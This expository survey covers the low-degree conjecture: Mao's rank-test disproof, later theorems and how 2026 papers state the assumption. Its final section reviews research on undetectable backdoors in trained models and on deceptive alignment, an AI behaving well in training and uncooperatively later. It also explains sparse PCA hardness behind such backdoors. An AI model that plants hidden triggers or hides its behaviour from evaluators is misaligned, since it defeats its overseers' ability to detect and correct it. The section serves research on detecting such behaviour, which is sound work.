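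We add the columns one at a time. If the first $k$ are independent, the next column depends on them only if every polynomial of degree at most 3 that is zero at the first $k$ strings is also zero at the new one. Let $V$ be the set of strings where all these polynomials are zero. Two polynomials of degree at most 3 that agree on the first $k$ strings also agree on $V$, so at most $k$ polynomials of this degree can be linearly independent on $V$.

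But *Reed-Muller codes for random erasures and errors* (2014) uses the fact that there are at least $\binom{100-t}{\le3}$ independent polynomials on any set of more than $2^{100-t}$ strings. For $t=28$ this number is 62,269, which is more than $k$. So $V$ has at most $2^{72}$ strings, and a new random string is in $V$ with probability at most $2^{-28}$. The chance of any dependence among all 60,000 columns is less than one in 4,000.

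Mao relies on a sharper theorem from *Vanishing Spaces of Random Sets and Applications to Reed-Muller Codes* (Bhandari, Harsha and colleagues, 2022). If the degree $s$ is at most a small constant times $T$, the columns are almost certainly independent even when their number is any fixed fraction of the number of rows, such as 99%.

### Low rank despite noise

Under the planted distribution without noise, the edge between anchor $i$ and vertex $j$ is $B(v_i,\phi(x_j))$. Once $B$ and the anchor are fixed, this is a sum of some of the polynomials $f_1,\dots,f_K$ evaluated at the hidden point $x_j$, so it is a polynomial of degree at most $r$ in $m$ hidden bits. By the product rule, every row of the matrix lists the values of a polynomial of degree at most $rs$ at the hidden points, so the rank is at most $\binom{m}{\le rs}$ however many columns there are.

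Suppose that $r=2$ and $m=16$ in the example with 100 anchors. Without noise, the 60,000 columns then have rank at most 14,893. If the noise resamples each edge with probability 1%, it leaves all 100 edges in a column untouched with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. The roughly 22,000 untouched columns still have rank at most 14,893, and each of the other 38,000 raises the rank by at most one. The total rank is therefore at most about 53,000, which is 7,000 short of full rank.

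Noise defeats Gaussian elimination on random linear equations because elimination combines thousands of equations into each final row. In Mao's matrix, however, a redrawn edge affects only one vertex's column. The untouched columns keep all their relations, and the rank reflects these relations even when the untouched columns are unknown.

The example illustrates only the test. With 60,000 of the 65,536 possible points in use, many small sets of evaluation vectors would add up to zero, so small sets of edges would not look random. Mao's proof requires choosing the number of hidden bits, the number of anchors and the noise rate together. In the revised version of the paper, the test uses only about $\sqrt n$ vertices besides the anchors. *Low-degree hardness rules out eigenvalue tests but not eigenvector tests* restates the result in this form. The untouched columns span at most $n^{1/4}$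 dimensions, and if the noise rate is small enough, there are still many more than $n^{1/4}$ of them. In contrast, $\sqrt n$ random columns are almost certainly independent. With slightly more than $\sqrt n$ rows, finding the rank takes roughly $n^{1.5}$ steps.

Mao's test still works after the vertices are relabelled, because reordering the columns, or reordering the anchors and hence the rows, does not change the rank. The earlier counterexamples from codes all had to recover a codeword, so the decoder needed to know the position of each symbol. The same is true of *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, which also combines a Reed–Muller code with vectors that have no short dependency. Mao's test establishes only that the edges depend in a simple way on few hidden bits, without recovering the form $B$ or any hidden point.

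### Noise, degree and sampling

Mao proves that the test works at some fixed noise rate, but doesn't give a value. The proof must satisfy several inequalities, some of which contain constants from earlier theorems that nobody has worked out. The sizes involved can still be estimated roughly. For $r=3$, the uniformity proof in Mao's first version needs more than $9\log_2 n$ hidden bits per vertex. The products must then have a very low degree compared with $\log n$, or the planted columns would span too large a space. To get enough rows from such products, the test needs at least about $100{,}000\log_2 n$ anchors, which is three million for a graph with a billion vertices.

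Every additional anchor makes noise more likely to spoil a column. By this estimate, the test tolerates noise only at rates below one in 100,000, and the faster version, which satisfies stricter inequalities, tolerates even less. These limits come from the proof, and a better analysis might raise them considerably. The conjecture is still false, because it predicted hardness at every fixed rate. But the theorem leaves open whether the problem is hard for polynomial-time algorithms when the noise redraws, say, half of all pairs.

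Mao's result is also limited in degree. Increasing $r$ makes the advantage zero through any fixed power of $\log n$, but the result does not reach a power of $n$. The 2025 construction reaches degree $n^{1-6\varepsilon}$, but with a quasi-polynomial running time. So neither construction rules out a weaker conjecture for symmetric, noisy graphs, which would predict that polynomial-time algorithms fail only if the advantage stays bounded through a higher degree, such as $n^{0.01}$. Many low-degree lower bounds do not reach such a degree. For planted clique just below $\sqrt n$, the known bound stops at about $(\log n)^2$, a range that Mao's example with $r=3$ covers.

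A third limit is that Mao's algorithm for sampling the planted graphs needs advice, meaning stored information that depends only on $n$, although the test does not. The sampler needs it because the counting arguments show that a suitable subspace and suitable points exist but do not construct them. The advice is the list of evaluation vectors, which takes $O(n(\log n)^r)$ bits. Given this list, the algorithm flips the coins for $B$, shuffles the vertices and computes every edge in polynomial time.

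Hopkins's conjecture does not require that the planted distribution can be sampled efficiently, so this is not a flaw in the disproof. It would matter for a revised conjecture that covered only data generated efficiently without stored advice. Mao leaves open whether that version has a counterexample. The restriction would be natural in cryptography, where someone has to generate the data. But it seems unlikely to save the conjecture by itself, since random choices of the subspace and points almost always succeed. A counterexample would still need an efficient procedure for which the exact uniformity holds.

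### Tensors, Gaussian data and sublinear time

Mao's approach also works for data with one bit for every group of $k$ vertices. For triples, a random alternating form that takes three vectors replaces $B$. A set of $t$ triples involves at most $3t$ vertices, so the bits on any set of up to $L/3$ triples are still exactly uniform, compared with up to $L/2$ pairs in the original. For the rank test, each anchor becomes a pair of vertices, and the bit that this pair shares with vertex $j$ is again a polynomial of degree at most $r$ in the hidden bits of $j$.

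For Gaussian data, Mao stores the bits in the signs of the entries, as Buhai and colleagues did. This refutes the version of the conjecture with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, now with a polynomial-time algorithm. The construction again tolerates very little noise, since a resampling rate below one in 100,000 corresponds to a noise level $\delta$ below one in a billion.

If the test can look up individual pairs directly, it can also run in less time than it takes to read the whole graph. With $\sqrt n$ vertices besides the anchors, it looks at only on the order of $\sqrt n\log n$ pairs. The same argument works with $n^{\delta}$ vertices for any fixed $\delta>0$, although the test tolerates less noise as $\delta$ shrinks.

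*Low-degree hardness rules out eigenvalue tests but not eigenvector tests* builds its polynomial-time example from the Gaussian version. It hides Mao's bits in the eigenvectors of a random matrix, specifically in the signs of one block of the projection onto the leading eigenvectors. The construction rotates the eigenvectors until most signs in the block match the hidden bits, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The signs can't be overwritten directly because a projection matrix has to equal its own square.

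Only some rows of the projection then carry the hidden bits, and a random relabelling conceals which ones. The test takes a fixed list of order $\log n$ rows and tries every subset of the right size as anchors, which is efficient because the list has only polynomially many subsets. The rank test looks less fragile than one would expect from the noise rates, since it still works when most potential anchors are useless and noise has also disturbed the eigenvectors.

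### What a repaired conjecture would have to exclude

Mao concludes that the conjecture needs a further condition, perhaps one on how the planted distribution arises. A repaired version should exclude algebraic structure of this kind when an efficient algorithm can still detect it after resampling. Mao also notes a connection to the McEliece cryptosystem, whose security depends on disguising a code's structure.

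Cryptanalysts have used a similar calculation against variants of that scheme built on Reed–Solomon codes. They multiply codewords entry by entry and compute the dimension of the space the products span. Each Reed–Solomon codeword comes from a polynomial with, for example, 100 coefficients. The product of two such polynomials has only 199 coefficients, so the products span at most 199 dimensions. Products of codewords from a random code of dimension 100 typically span 5,050 dimensions if the code is long enough. Reordering the positions of the code changes neither number. Cryptanalysts therefore already knew the idea behind the rank test, but nobody had used it against the low-degree conjecture.

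Mao's suggestion is hard to turn into a precise condition. A conjecture that excluded every structure an efficient algorithm can detect would be true by definition, and useless for predicting hardness. A conjecture that excluded only low-degree polynomials over a finite field would avoid this counterexample, but perhaps not others. The noise and symmetry conditions were also natural and easy to check, and they were supposed to exclude algebraic algorithms. Mao leaves finding better assumptions as an open problem.

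### The role of AI models

Mao used several of OpenAI's GPT models and describes their role in some detail. In the first prompts, Mao presented constructions based on tensor codes, which arrange codewords in a table, and asked whether they could be made invariant under all relabellings of the vertices while keeping an efficient decoder. GPT 5.4's output was that the approach could not achieve both.

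Mao then took an idea from Jia and Vijayaraghavan's work on hidden subspaces and guessed that the codes might be detectable from unusually small eigenvalues or singular values. Mao shuffled codewords at random, applied various transformations to the resulting matrices, and examined their spectra. These constructions did not yet use a carefully chosen subspace and evaluation points, and without them Mao found it hard to combine zero low-degree advantage with a clear enough difference in the spectrum.

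GPT 5.6 was then given the idea of keeping only some positions of a code, chosen so that no short dependency remains, and asked whether this could lower the advantage while preserving the difference. Several rounds of discussion led to the final construction and the rank argument. For the revised version, Mao used GPT 6 to reduce the running time of the test from an unspecified polynomial to $O(n^2)$. Mao checked, simplified and organised every proof independently.

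The final result is consistent with GPT 5.4's answer, which concerned constructions with an efficient decoder. The proof works without decoding because a distinguisher only has to decide whether a signal is present.

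## What has been proved about low-degree hardness, and how it is used since the disproof

After Mao's disproof, a low-degree calculation on symmetric, noisy data no longer implies, even conjecturally, that every polynomial-time algorithm fails. The question of what it does imply was open for years. The American Institute of Mathematics workshop summary *Low-degree polynomial methods in average-case complexity* lists the question of which concrete algorithms a vanishing advantage rigorously rules out, and announces three partial answers. Hsieh and colleagues published the proofs in January 2026.

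### Bit strings with full symmetry

The strongest of the three theorems concerns strings of $n$ bits. Under the null distribution $Q$, each bit is independently 1 with some fixed probability. The planted distribution $P$ is unchanged by every reordering of the bits, and resampling noise acts at rate $\varepsilon$. Suppose the squared advantage is at most $\delta$ through some degree $D\ge C(\log n)/\varepsilon$, where $C$ depends only on the null. Then the total variation distance between the null and the noisy planted distribution is at most a constant times

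$$\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The two error probabilities of any test add up to at least 1 minus this distance. So if $\delta$ tends to zero, no test does noticeably better than a coin toss, however long it runs. Hopkins had conjectured only that polynomial-time algorithms fail at strong detection. But the theorem requires the advantage to vanish, and may imply nothing if the advantage only stays bounded.

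The proof starts from the fact that, with full symmetry, only the number of 1s matters. Under the null this number has a binomial distribution, which comes with its own orthonormal polynomials $K_1,K_2,\dots$, where $K_i$ has degree $i$. Noise multiplies the planted mean of $K_i$ by $(1-\varepsilon)^i$, so the chi-squared divergence after noise is

$$\sum_{i\ge1}(1-\varepsilon)^{2i}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P K_i\big)^2.$$

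The terms through degree $D$ add up to at most $\delta$. Noise multiplies each later term by at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{2D}$, but before noise their total can be exponentially large, for example when the planted string is all 1s with probability one in a million. Hsieh and colleagues therefore discard the planted strings whose count of 1s lies more than about $\sqrt{\log n}$ standard deviations from its mean. Such strings are rare because the low moments nearly match those of the null. Every remaining count has a null probability of at least some power of $1/n$, which limits the divergence to a power of $n$. A degree of order $(\log n)/\varepsilon$ is then enough for the noise to cancel it.

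For a million fair coin flips and a cut at six standard deviations, the divergence before noise is below $10^{11}$. With 10% noise and $D=150$, the high-degree terms shrink by a factor of $0.81^{150}$ and total less than 0.002. Discarding strings also shifts the low-degree means slightly, and bounding that shift requires a separate argument.

The workshop summary describes the result as showing no gap between what is possible and what can be done efficiently for such data. This limits the theorem's use, because it confirms the low-degree prediction only where there is no computational barrier to explain. It does not apply to planted clique or community detection.

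It also does not conflict with the counterexamples. Holmgren and Wein's codewords lack the symmetry it requires, and their symmetric example consists of real numbers. The graphs of Buhai and colleagues and of Mao are invariant only under relabelling of the vertices, so a test can use much more than the number of edges.

For graphs, the theorem's conclusion is false. A noisy planted clique of size $n^{0.4}$ is a counterexample, because its advantage vanishes up to a degree well above $\log n$, yet exhaustive search finds the clique.

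### Real numbers and matrices

Full symmetry is also a weaker restriction on real-valued data, because a sorted list of $n$ real numbers still contains $n$ numbers. For such data, Hsieh and colleagues consider all symmetric polynomials (those unchanged by reordering the entries) of degree at most $k$, where $k$ can be as large as a small multiple of $\log n/\log\log n$. If the advantage against a Gaussian null is small enough up to a degree of order $k^2\log n$, then after Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise is applied, the joint distribution of these polynomials' values is nearly the same as under the null. No algorithm that uses only those values can then reliably distinguish the noisy data from the null.

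The proof uses the characteristic function $\mathbb{E}\,e^{i\xi p}$ of a polynomial $p$. Two probability densities differ at any point by at most $\frac{1}{2\pi}$ times the integral over $\xi$ of the absolute difference between their characteristic functions. At low frequencies, a Taylor expansion expresses each characteristic function in terms of the moments of $p$, which match. At high frequencies, the noise makes both functions small.

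The sum of the entries, scaled to variance 1, illustrates how the two parts combine. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, noise multiplies the planted characteristic function by $e^{-\xi^2/20}$, so frequencies beyond 12 can change the density by only about 0.0002, compared with a peak of 0.4. Below 12, the characteristic functions agree to within $10^{-12}$ if the first 440 moments match. The square of the sum is harder because its high moments grow too fast for the expansion. Hsieh and colleagues avoid this by working with sums of Hermite polynomials of the individual entries. These sums determine all the other symmetric polynomials.

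For symmetric Gaussian matrices, the theorem covers signed subgraph counts. A signed subgraph count is the sum, over all copies of a small connected graph, of the product of the matrix entries along the copy's edges. If the advantage vanishes through degree $\log n\cdot\log\log n$, no test based on the signed count of a single fixed-size subgraph can detect the planting once noise is added.

In sparse PCA, for example, suppose a $10^{10}\times10^{10}$ noise matrix contains a hidden direction with 10,000 non-zero coordinates and signal strength 1,000. Up to logarithmic factors, a strength of 100 is enough in principle, while known algorithms need 10,000. The advantage vanishes at this scaling, so every test of this kind fails. Ruling out spectral methods as well would require the theorem for subgraphs of size about $\log n$, which the proof does not cover.

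The Gaussian version of Mao's construction also satisfies this theorem's assumptions, so every such count fails on it. The rank test succeeds because it multiplies up to order $\log n$ entries at a time and then looks for linear relations modulo 2 among many vertices.

### Spectral methods, statistical queries and message passing

Hsieh and colleagues restate a result that Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira proved earlier for independent Gaussian entries or fair signs. Suppose a polynomial of degree at most $D/2$ has mean at least $A$ under the planted distribution, and exceeds some smaller positive number $B$ under the null only with probability exponentially small in $D$. Then the advantage through degree $D$ cannot vanish.

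This rules out spectral methods that use a matrix whose entries are constant-degree polynomials in the data and whose largest planted eigenvalue exceeds the absolute value of every null eigenvalue by a constant factor. The null eigenvalues may break their bound with probability at most a suitable power of $1/n$. The trace of a suitable power of the matrix, of order $\log n$, would then be a polynomial of degree $O(\log n)$ that separates the planted and null distributions. No such polynomial exists if the advantage vanishes up to a degree that is a high enough multiple of $\log n$. The largest-eigenvalue example of Buhai and colleagues lacks the constant-factor gap.

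For data made up of independent samples, Brennan and colleagues connected the low-degree advantage to statistical dimension, a quantity used to prove lower bounds for statistical query algorithms. Under suitable conditions, a bound on either quantity also bounds the other. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, the conditions are milder for deriving low-degree hardness from statistical-query hardness than for the reverse. The link is useful because a statistical query algorithm may do unlimited computation on the averages it receives.

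The two classes of algorithms are still not equivalent. For planted constraint problems, statistical query algorithms need quadratically more constraints than the best known polynomial-time algorithms. They also do worse on tensor PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction in a noisy tensor. This is because estimating a matrix's largest eigenvalue from approximate averages takes more samples than computing it directly.

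For approximate message passing, the comparison extends to the exact size of the error. In rank-one matrix estimation, the data are $Y=\theta\theta^\top/\sqrt n+W$, where $W$ is Gaussian noise and the coordinates of $\theta$ are independent draws of a random variable $\Theta$. A single number $q_t$ describes how much the algorithm has learned after $t$ rounds. It starts at $q_0=0$ and follows

$$q_{t+1}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\Theta\mid\sqrt{q_t}\,\Theta+Z]\big)^2\Big],$$

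with $Z$ standard Gaussian. The value rises to the smallest solution of $q_{t+1}=q_t$, called $q_{\mathrm{AMP}}$, and the final mean squared error is $\mathbb{E}[\Theta^2]-q_{\mathrm{AMP}}$. When there is a larger solution, an estimator with unlimited time may reach it while message passing stays at the smaller one.

*Equivalence of Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials in Rank-One Matrix Estimation* (Montanari and Wein, 2022) proves that no constant-degree polynomial achieves a smaller limiting error than approximate message passing. The proof assumes that $\Theta$ has a nonzero mean. If the mean is zero, $q$ stays at 0 in the formula above.

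Lower bounds at constant degree give little evidence about polynomial-time algorithms. *Almost Sharp Equivalence between Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials* (Li, 2026) extended the lower bound to every degree that grows more slowly than $n^{1/60}$, including all powers of $\log n$. This version also requires $\Theta$ to have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

A polynomial's mean square depends on the signal as well as the noise, and averaging over the signal too early gives too weak a bound. Li therefore compares the problem with one that also provides a noisy reading $\sqrt{q_{\mathrm{AMP}}}\,\theta_i+Z_i$ of each coordinate. A weaker reading would leave out what polynomials can already learn, and a perfect one would make the bound trivial. The result concerns the limit of large $n$. For a signal of 0s and 1s, the error term in Li's most precise bound falls below 1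 only when $n$ exceeds $5\times10^{30}$, even at degree 1.

This equivalence does not hold for every problem. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* notes that in a graph of $n$ vertices, message passing can find planted cliques as small as about $\sqrt{n/e}$ vertices, or 61 when $n$ is 10,000, while other polynomial-time algorithms can find cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of $\sqrt n$.

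No general theorem yet shows that low-degree hardness implies hardness for sum-of-squares algorithms. The 2017 theorem of Hopkins and others shows that these algorithms can be turned into spectral methods on matrices with low-degree entries. But nobody has ruled out that a very large negative eigenvalue could hide the positive one that contains the signal, in which case low-degree polynomials might miss it.

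### Two ways to read a lower bound

Wein's survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, written a year before Mao's disproof, says a low-degree lower bound can be read conservatively, as a theorem about a restricted class of algorithms, or ambitiously, as a prediction about running time. No new algorithm can overturn the bound on the conservative reading.

One direction of the correspondence between degree and running time is easy to prove: an algorithm can evaluate a polynomial term by term if its coefficients are easy to compute. The other direction, that no algorithm with a similar running time does better than low-degree polynomials, is extrapolated from experience. Wein supports it mainly with a long list of problems on which low-degree polynomials succeed and fail under about the same conditions as the best known algorithms.

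Wein gives particular weight to the cases where low-degree polynomials succeed. If some polynomial of degree about $\log n$ works wherever an efficient algorithm is known, then the failure of such polynomials elsewhere is some evidence of hardness. In an unfamiliar setting, researchers should therefore prove that these polynomials work in the easy cases as well as that they fail in the hard ones. This check would expose the problem with robust subspace recovery, where polynomials miss an easy signal. But it can only compare polynomials with known algorithms, so it would not have exposed the problem with those graphs before Mao found the rank test, because nobody would have classed them as easy.

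Wein also suggests that the low-degree threshold can be meaningful even when a faster algorithm exists. For parity equations each involving three of $n$ unknowns, low-degree polynomials need about $n^{3/2}$ equations, far more than Gaussian elimination needs. If a constant fraction of the equations are wrong, no known efficient algorithm works with far fewer than $n^{3/2}$, so the low-degree threshold may be the threshold for noise-tolerant algorithms. Mao's test tolerates a constant rate of noise, so this interpretation cannot hold for every symmetric problem.

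### How papers in 2026 state the assumption

*Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (Yu, 2026), dated the same month as Mao's disproof, studies constraints on the order of $n$ items, such as a requirement that one item come between two others. When there are many random constraints, no ordering satisfies many more of them than a random ordering does. The task is to certify this efficiently. Yu gives a polynomial-time algorithm that needs about $n^{d/2}$ constraints, where $d$ depends on the type of constraint, and states that this threshold is correct "conditioned on the Low Degree Conjecture". For $d=3$ and 10,000 items, the threshold is about a million constraints, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired precision. Exhaustive search works with on the order of $n\log n$ constraints.

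The disproof does not affect Yu's lower bound for the restricted class. The bound also covers polynomials of low coordinate degree, whose terms each involve few entries but may depend on them in any way. The conditional statement now has to assume that the low-degree prediction is correct for this particular problem. Assuming the general conjecture would give no evidence of hardness, because anything follows from a false statement.

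Li makes that kind of assumption in the April 2026 paper on algorithmic contiguity. Li states the heuristic for "natural" problems without defining the word, but specifies in each theorem the testing problem for which it has to hold. The task in that problem is to decide whether all $M$ data sets are null or all but one are. The likelihood ratio is the average of the $M$ individual ratios, so the squared advantage is $M$ times smaller than for a single data set.

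Suppose the squared advantage for one data set is 1,000, and some efficient test catches half of all planted data sets with a false-alarm rate of one in ten million. If exactly one of 100,000 data sets is planted, the squared advantage falls to 0.01, so the heuristic predicts that even weak detection is hard. But running the test on every data set would catch the planted one about half the time, with a false alarm only about 1% of the time. So if the heuristic holds, the original test cannot exist. Li also shows that an efficient algorithm for locating a hidden signal would yield a test of this kind, so a bound on detection can serve as evidence that recovery is hard.

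The step depends on an assumption that would not follow even from Hopkins's original conjecture. Li acknowledges that the combined problem lacks the full symmetry that conjecture requires, since one can swap whole data sets but not single entries between them, and calls the results conditional evidence. Li also discusses a stronger conjecture from earlier work, in which the advantage of any sufficiently fast test is at most a constant times that of polynomials of matching degree. Detecting a hidden block in a Gaussian matrix is a counterexample, because a slow algorithm that is still within the conjecture's time limit has a far larger advantage than those polynomials. Li tentatively proposes repairing the conjecture by counting a test's advantage only up to $e^{O(D)}$.

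By October 2026, authors had begun to cite the disproof. In *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension*, Carpentier and Verzelen (2026) acknowledge it but still call low-degree failure one of the strongest available arguments for a computational barrier. Their theorem does not depend on the conjecture. It shows that low-degree polynomials need about $K^2d^{3/2}$ samples to cluster $2K$ groups in $d$ dimensions when there are many more groups than dimensions and the groups are only slightly separated. The previous bound was $dK^2$. With $d=1{,}023$ and about two million groups, the new bound is roughly $4\times10^{16}$ samples instead of $10^{15}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. They do not have a matching algorithm.

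The hard example takes its group centres from an error-correcting code, so that the low moments of the data look random. The same kind of structure made the counterexamples possible, but the noise here is much stronger. With $d=1{,}023$ and a squared separation of 10, each observed bit agrees with its centre's sign only about 55% of the time, as if 90% of the bits had been redrawn at random. Mao's proof works only at very low noise rates. If someone found an algebraic algorithm for these data, the theorem would no longer be evidence that clustering is slow, even though the algorithm might not help with clustering in general.

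*Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) keeps the conjecture as a "heuristic conjecture" for many natural problems, but proves lower bounds against a larger class, polynomial threshold functions. These functions compare the value of a polynomial with a cutoff, and a bound on the advantage does not rule them out. Stronger theorems of this kind make the conservative reading more informative without any new conjecture.

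### Comparing the possible responses

No counterexample gives a faster algorithm for planted clique, community detection or the usual forms of sparse PCA, so keeping the heuristic for familiar problems like these is consistent with the evidence. But familiarity is a poor guide to where the heuristic fails. Wein's list of its successes includes finding a planted vector in a random subspace, yet lattice basis reduction beats the low-degree prediction for that problem when the vector consists of exact signs. The heuristic also fails for robust subspace recovery, another long-studied problem. Whether it holds depends on the choice of distribution and the precision of the data as much as on the problem. Limiting the heuristic to "natural" problems has the further disadvantage that one can always call a problem unnatural after an algorithm has solved it.

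Mao suggests adding a condition against algebraic structure, which would give a claim that others could test. The condition would exclude the counterexamples built from codes, including Mao's own, but not the hidden subspaces, the trees or the largest-eigenvalue example, which involve no arithmetic over a finite field. The earlier conditions on noise and on the null distribution would therefore have to stay. Algebraic structure can also be hard to see, as in the eigenvector example derived from Mao's construction. A ban on all algebraic structure would exclude Carpentier and Verzelen's clustering example, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

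Another possible condition is that an efficient algorithm can generate the planted data without stored advice. Mao's revised paper leaves little room to repair the conjecture this way, because most of the construction can be made explicit and the only remaining advice is a seed of order $(\log n)^r$ bits. Finding a good seed in polynomial time is still an open problem.

Claiming only that a restricted class of algorithms fails is the one response to the disproof that no counterexample can refute. For Mao's graphs, it would have been correct to claim only that low-degree polynomials fail. But a cryptographer could not have learned from that claim whether the graphs were safe to use, since a test recognises them in about the time it takes to read the data. Anyone who needs hardness against all efficient algorithms must add an assumption about the specific problem and support it with something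 besides the low-degree calculation, such as a reduction from a problem that people have tried hard to solve.

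## 2022 to 2026: claims that hidden model behaviour is hard to detect, and the evidence behind them

The claim that nobody can efficiently detect a backdoor in a trained model fits the framework of null and planted data. The data are all the weights of a single model. Under the null distribution the model was trained honestly, and under the planted distribution it contains a backdoor.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave precise definitions of white-box and black-box undetectability. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no polynomial-time distinguisher can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones, given their complete descriptions. Black-box undetectability is weaker because the distinguisher can only run the model on inputs of its choice and cannot see the model's description.

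The meaning of such a claim depends on the null distribution. If a network's first layer is random by design, the training procedure specifies the null exactly, usually as independent Gaussian weights. Nobody knows the null for a classifier whose weights all come from ordinary training. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) therefore define their own null as a fixed pre-trained classifier with a little Gaussian noise added to some of its weights. They argue that the noise leaves nearly all predictions unchanged, so a detector that flags the noisy model raises a false alarm. This definition is reasonable, but honest providers do not normally add such noise. A platform that could recognise the noise might reject every model that has it and still accept almost every honest one.

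### Backdoors and deceptive alignment

Alignment researchers also study this problem because they worry about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on alignment theory, compares such a system to a backdoored model. The original model corresponds to one that is reliably cooperative, and the trigger to any clue that the system is no longer in training. In both cases the two models behave almost identically on ordinary inputs, so testing on those inputs reveals little.

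Backdoors differ from deceptive alignment mainly in that an attacker plants them on purpose, whereas deceptive alignment would arise from ordinary training. Using backdoors as a stand-in therefore treats the training process as an adversary. ARC points out that this is difficult because an unconstrained adversary always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. A proof that some backdoor is undetectable shows that no efficient method can detect all hidden behaviour, but not that training would produce undetectable behaviour.

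### Claims that do not need low-degree evidence

Some of the claims rest on general cryptographic assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any model can be given a black-box undetectable backdoor if secure digital signatures exist. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm with query access can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Secure signatures require only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them.

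A stronger tool, indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites programs so that if two programs behave the same way, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. Kalavasis and others used it in 2024 to extend white-box claims to a class of neural networks and language models. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), even the honest models in that work must contain obfuscated circuits. This makes the null much less natural than a network with random weights.

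Another white-box claim concerns random Fourier features, a learning method that passes data through cosines of random projections. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor in such a model can be undetectable if continuous learning with errors (CLWE) is hard. The reduction from worst-case lattice problems supports this assumption when there is enough noise. Low-degree polynomials also fail on CLWE, but the claim does not depend on that evidence.

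In a July 2026 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a class of deep networks can contain a backdoor that barely changes the distribution of the weights, so their undetectability result needs no hardness assumption. The first layer of these networks is a fixed random Gaussian matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $p$. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. With a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers, this is about 0.01, so even a distinguisher with unlimited computing time would do hardly better than guessing.

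This is possible because every honest model already maps some pairs of different inputs to almost the same output. The backdoor is knowledge of how to produce such pairs. The proof uses cryptographic assumptions only to show that nobody else can find comparable pairs efficiently. The theorem also requires integer inputs and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, so it does not cover every deep network.

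Bogdanov and colleagues also note that, in the 2022 CLWE construction, someone without the key can efficiently produce adversarial inputs at least as strong as those produced with it. An undetectable backdoor therefore does not always let its owner do something others cannot.

### The sparse PCA problem

The remaining claims assume that sparse PCA is hard, and low-degree calculations are a substantial part of the evidence for that assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues claim that, under this assumption, a backdoor can be white-box undetectable in a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU features, which replace negative values with zero. Choudhary and colleagues make a similar claim for pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

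In the sparse PCA problem, the data consist of $m$ independent samples of $d$ numbers each. Under the null distribution, all the numbers are independent standard Gaussians. Under the planted distribution, each sample is Gaussian with covariance matrix

$$I_d+\theta\,vv^\top,$$

where $v$ is a hidden unit vector with only $k$ nonzero coordinates. The variance is $1+\theta$ along $v$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The number $\theta$ is called the spike. In a network with random features, one sample is the list of weights leading into one hidden unit, so $m$ is the number of hidden units and $d$ the number of inputs.

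The simplest test ignores sparsity and computes the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. With as many samples as coordinates, this eigenvalue is about 4 under the null. A spike of 2 raises it to about 4.5, but a spike of 1 or less leaves it at 4. In general the test works when $\theta$ exceeds $\sqrt{d/m}$.

Diagonal thresholding uses the sparsity of $v$ by computing the sample variance of each coordinate and checking whether the largest is unusually high. If the nonzero coordinates of $v$ are all $\pm1/\sqrt k$, the spike raises the variance of each from 1 to $1+\theta/k$. Suppose there are 10,000 samples and 10,000 coordinates, and $\theta = 0.9$. Without a spike, each sample variance fluctuates around 1 with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/10{,}000}$, or 0.014, and the largest of the 10,000 exceeds 1 by about 0.06.

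The test detects the ten affected coordinates when $k=10$, because each has an excess of about 0.09. With $k=100$, the excess is only 0.009 per coordinate, less than one standard deviation, so the test can't distinguish the affected coordinates from the others.

The spike with $k=100$ is still detectable in principle, by measuring the variance of the data along every direction with 100 nonzero coordinates of equal size. In the planted data, the right direction has variance of about 1.9, while a counting argument shows that in null data probably no such direction exceeds 1.6. But this search is impractical because there are more than $10^{271}$ directions to try.

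Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, give the general detection thresholds for $k$ up to about $\sqrt m$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, detection is possible in principle when $\theta$ is above $\sqrt{k/m}$, but the best known polynomial-time algorithms need $\theta$ above $k/\sqrt m$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt k$. For larger $k$, the best known efficient method is the largest-eigenvalue test, at least when $d$ and $m$ are comparable.

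### The reduction from planted clique

The strongest evidence that this gap is real comes from a reduction from planted clique. Brennan and Bresler give an efficient procedure that turns a graph into a set of samples for sparse PCA, without using any information about whether the graph contains a planted clique. A random graph becomes almost exactly null data, and a graph with a planted clique becomes almost exactly planted data. An efficient detector for sparse PCA would therefore also detect planted cliques.

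Earlier reductions turned each row of the graph's adjacency matrix into one sample. This lost some of the signal, because a clique occupies the same set of rows and columns, while the sparse direction in the samples affects only the columns. Brennan and Bresler instead map the graph to the sample covariance matrix, which has one row and one column for each coordinate. If edges are written as $+1$ and non-edges as $-1$, the clique raises the average of every entry between two of its vertices. The sparse direction $v$ similarly changes the covariance between any two of its nonzero coordinates.

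The procedure must then correct several differences between the two matrices:

1. A covariance matrix has a raised diagonal entry for every coordinate of $v$, but an adjacency matrix has only zeros on its diagonal. The reduction places the graph inside a larger matrix so that the missing signal appears in the right places, although the procedure does not know where the clique is.
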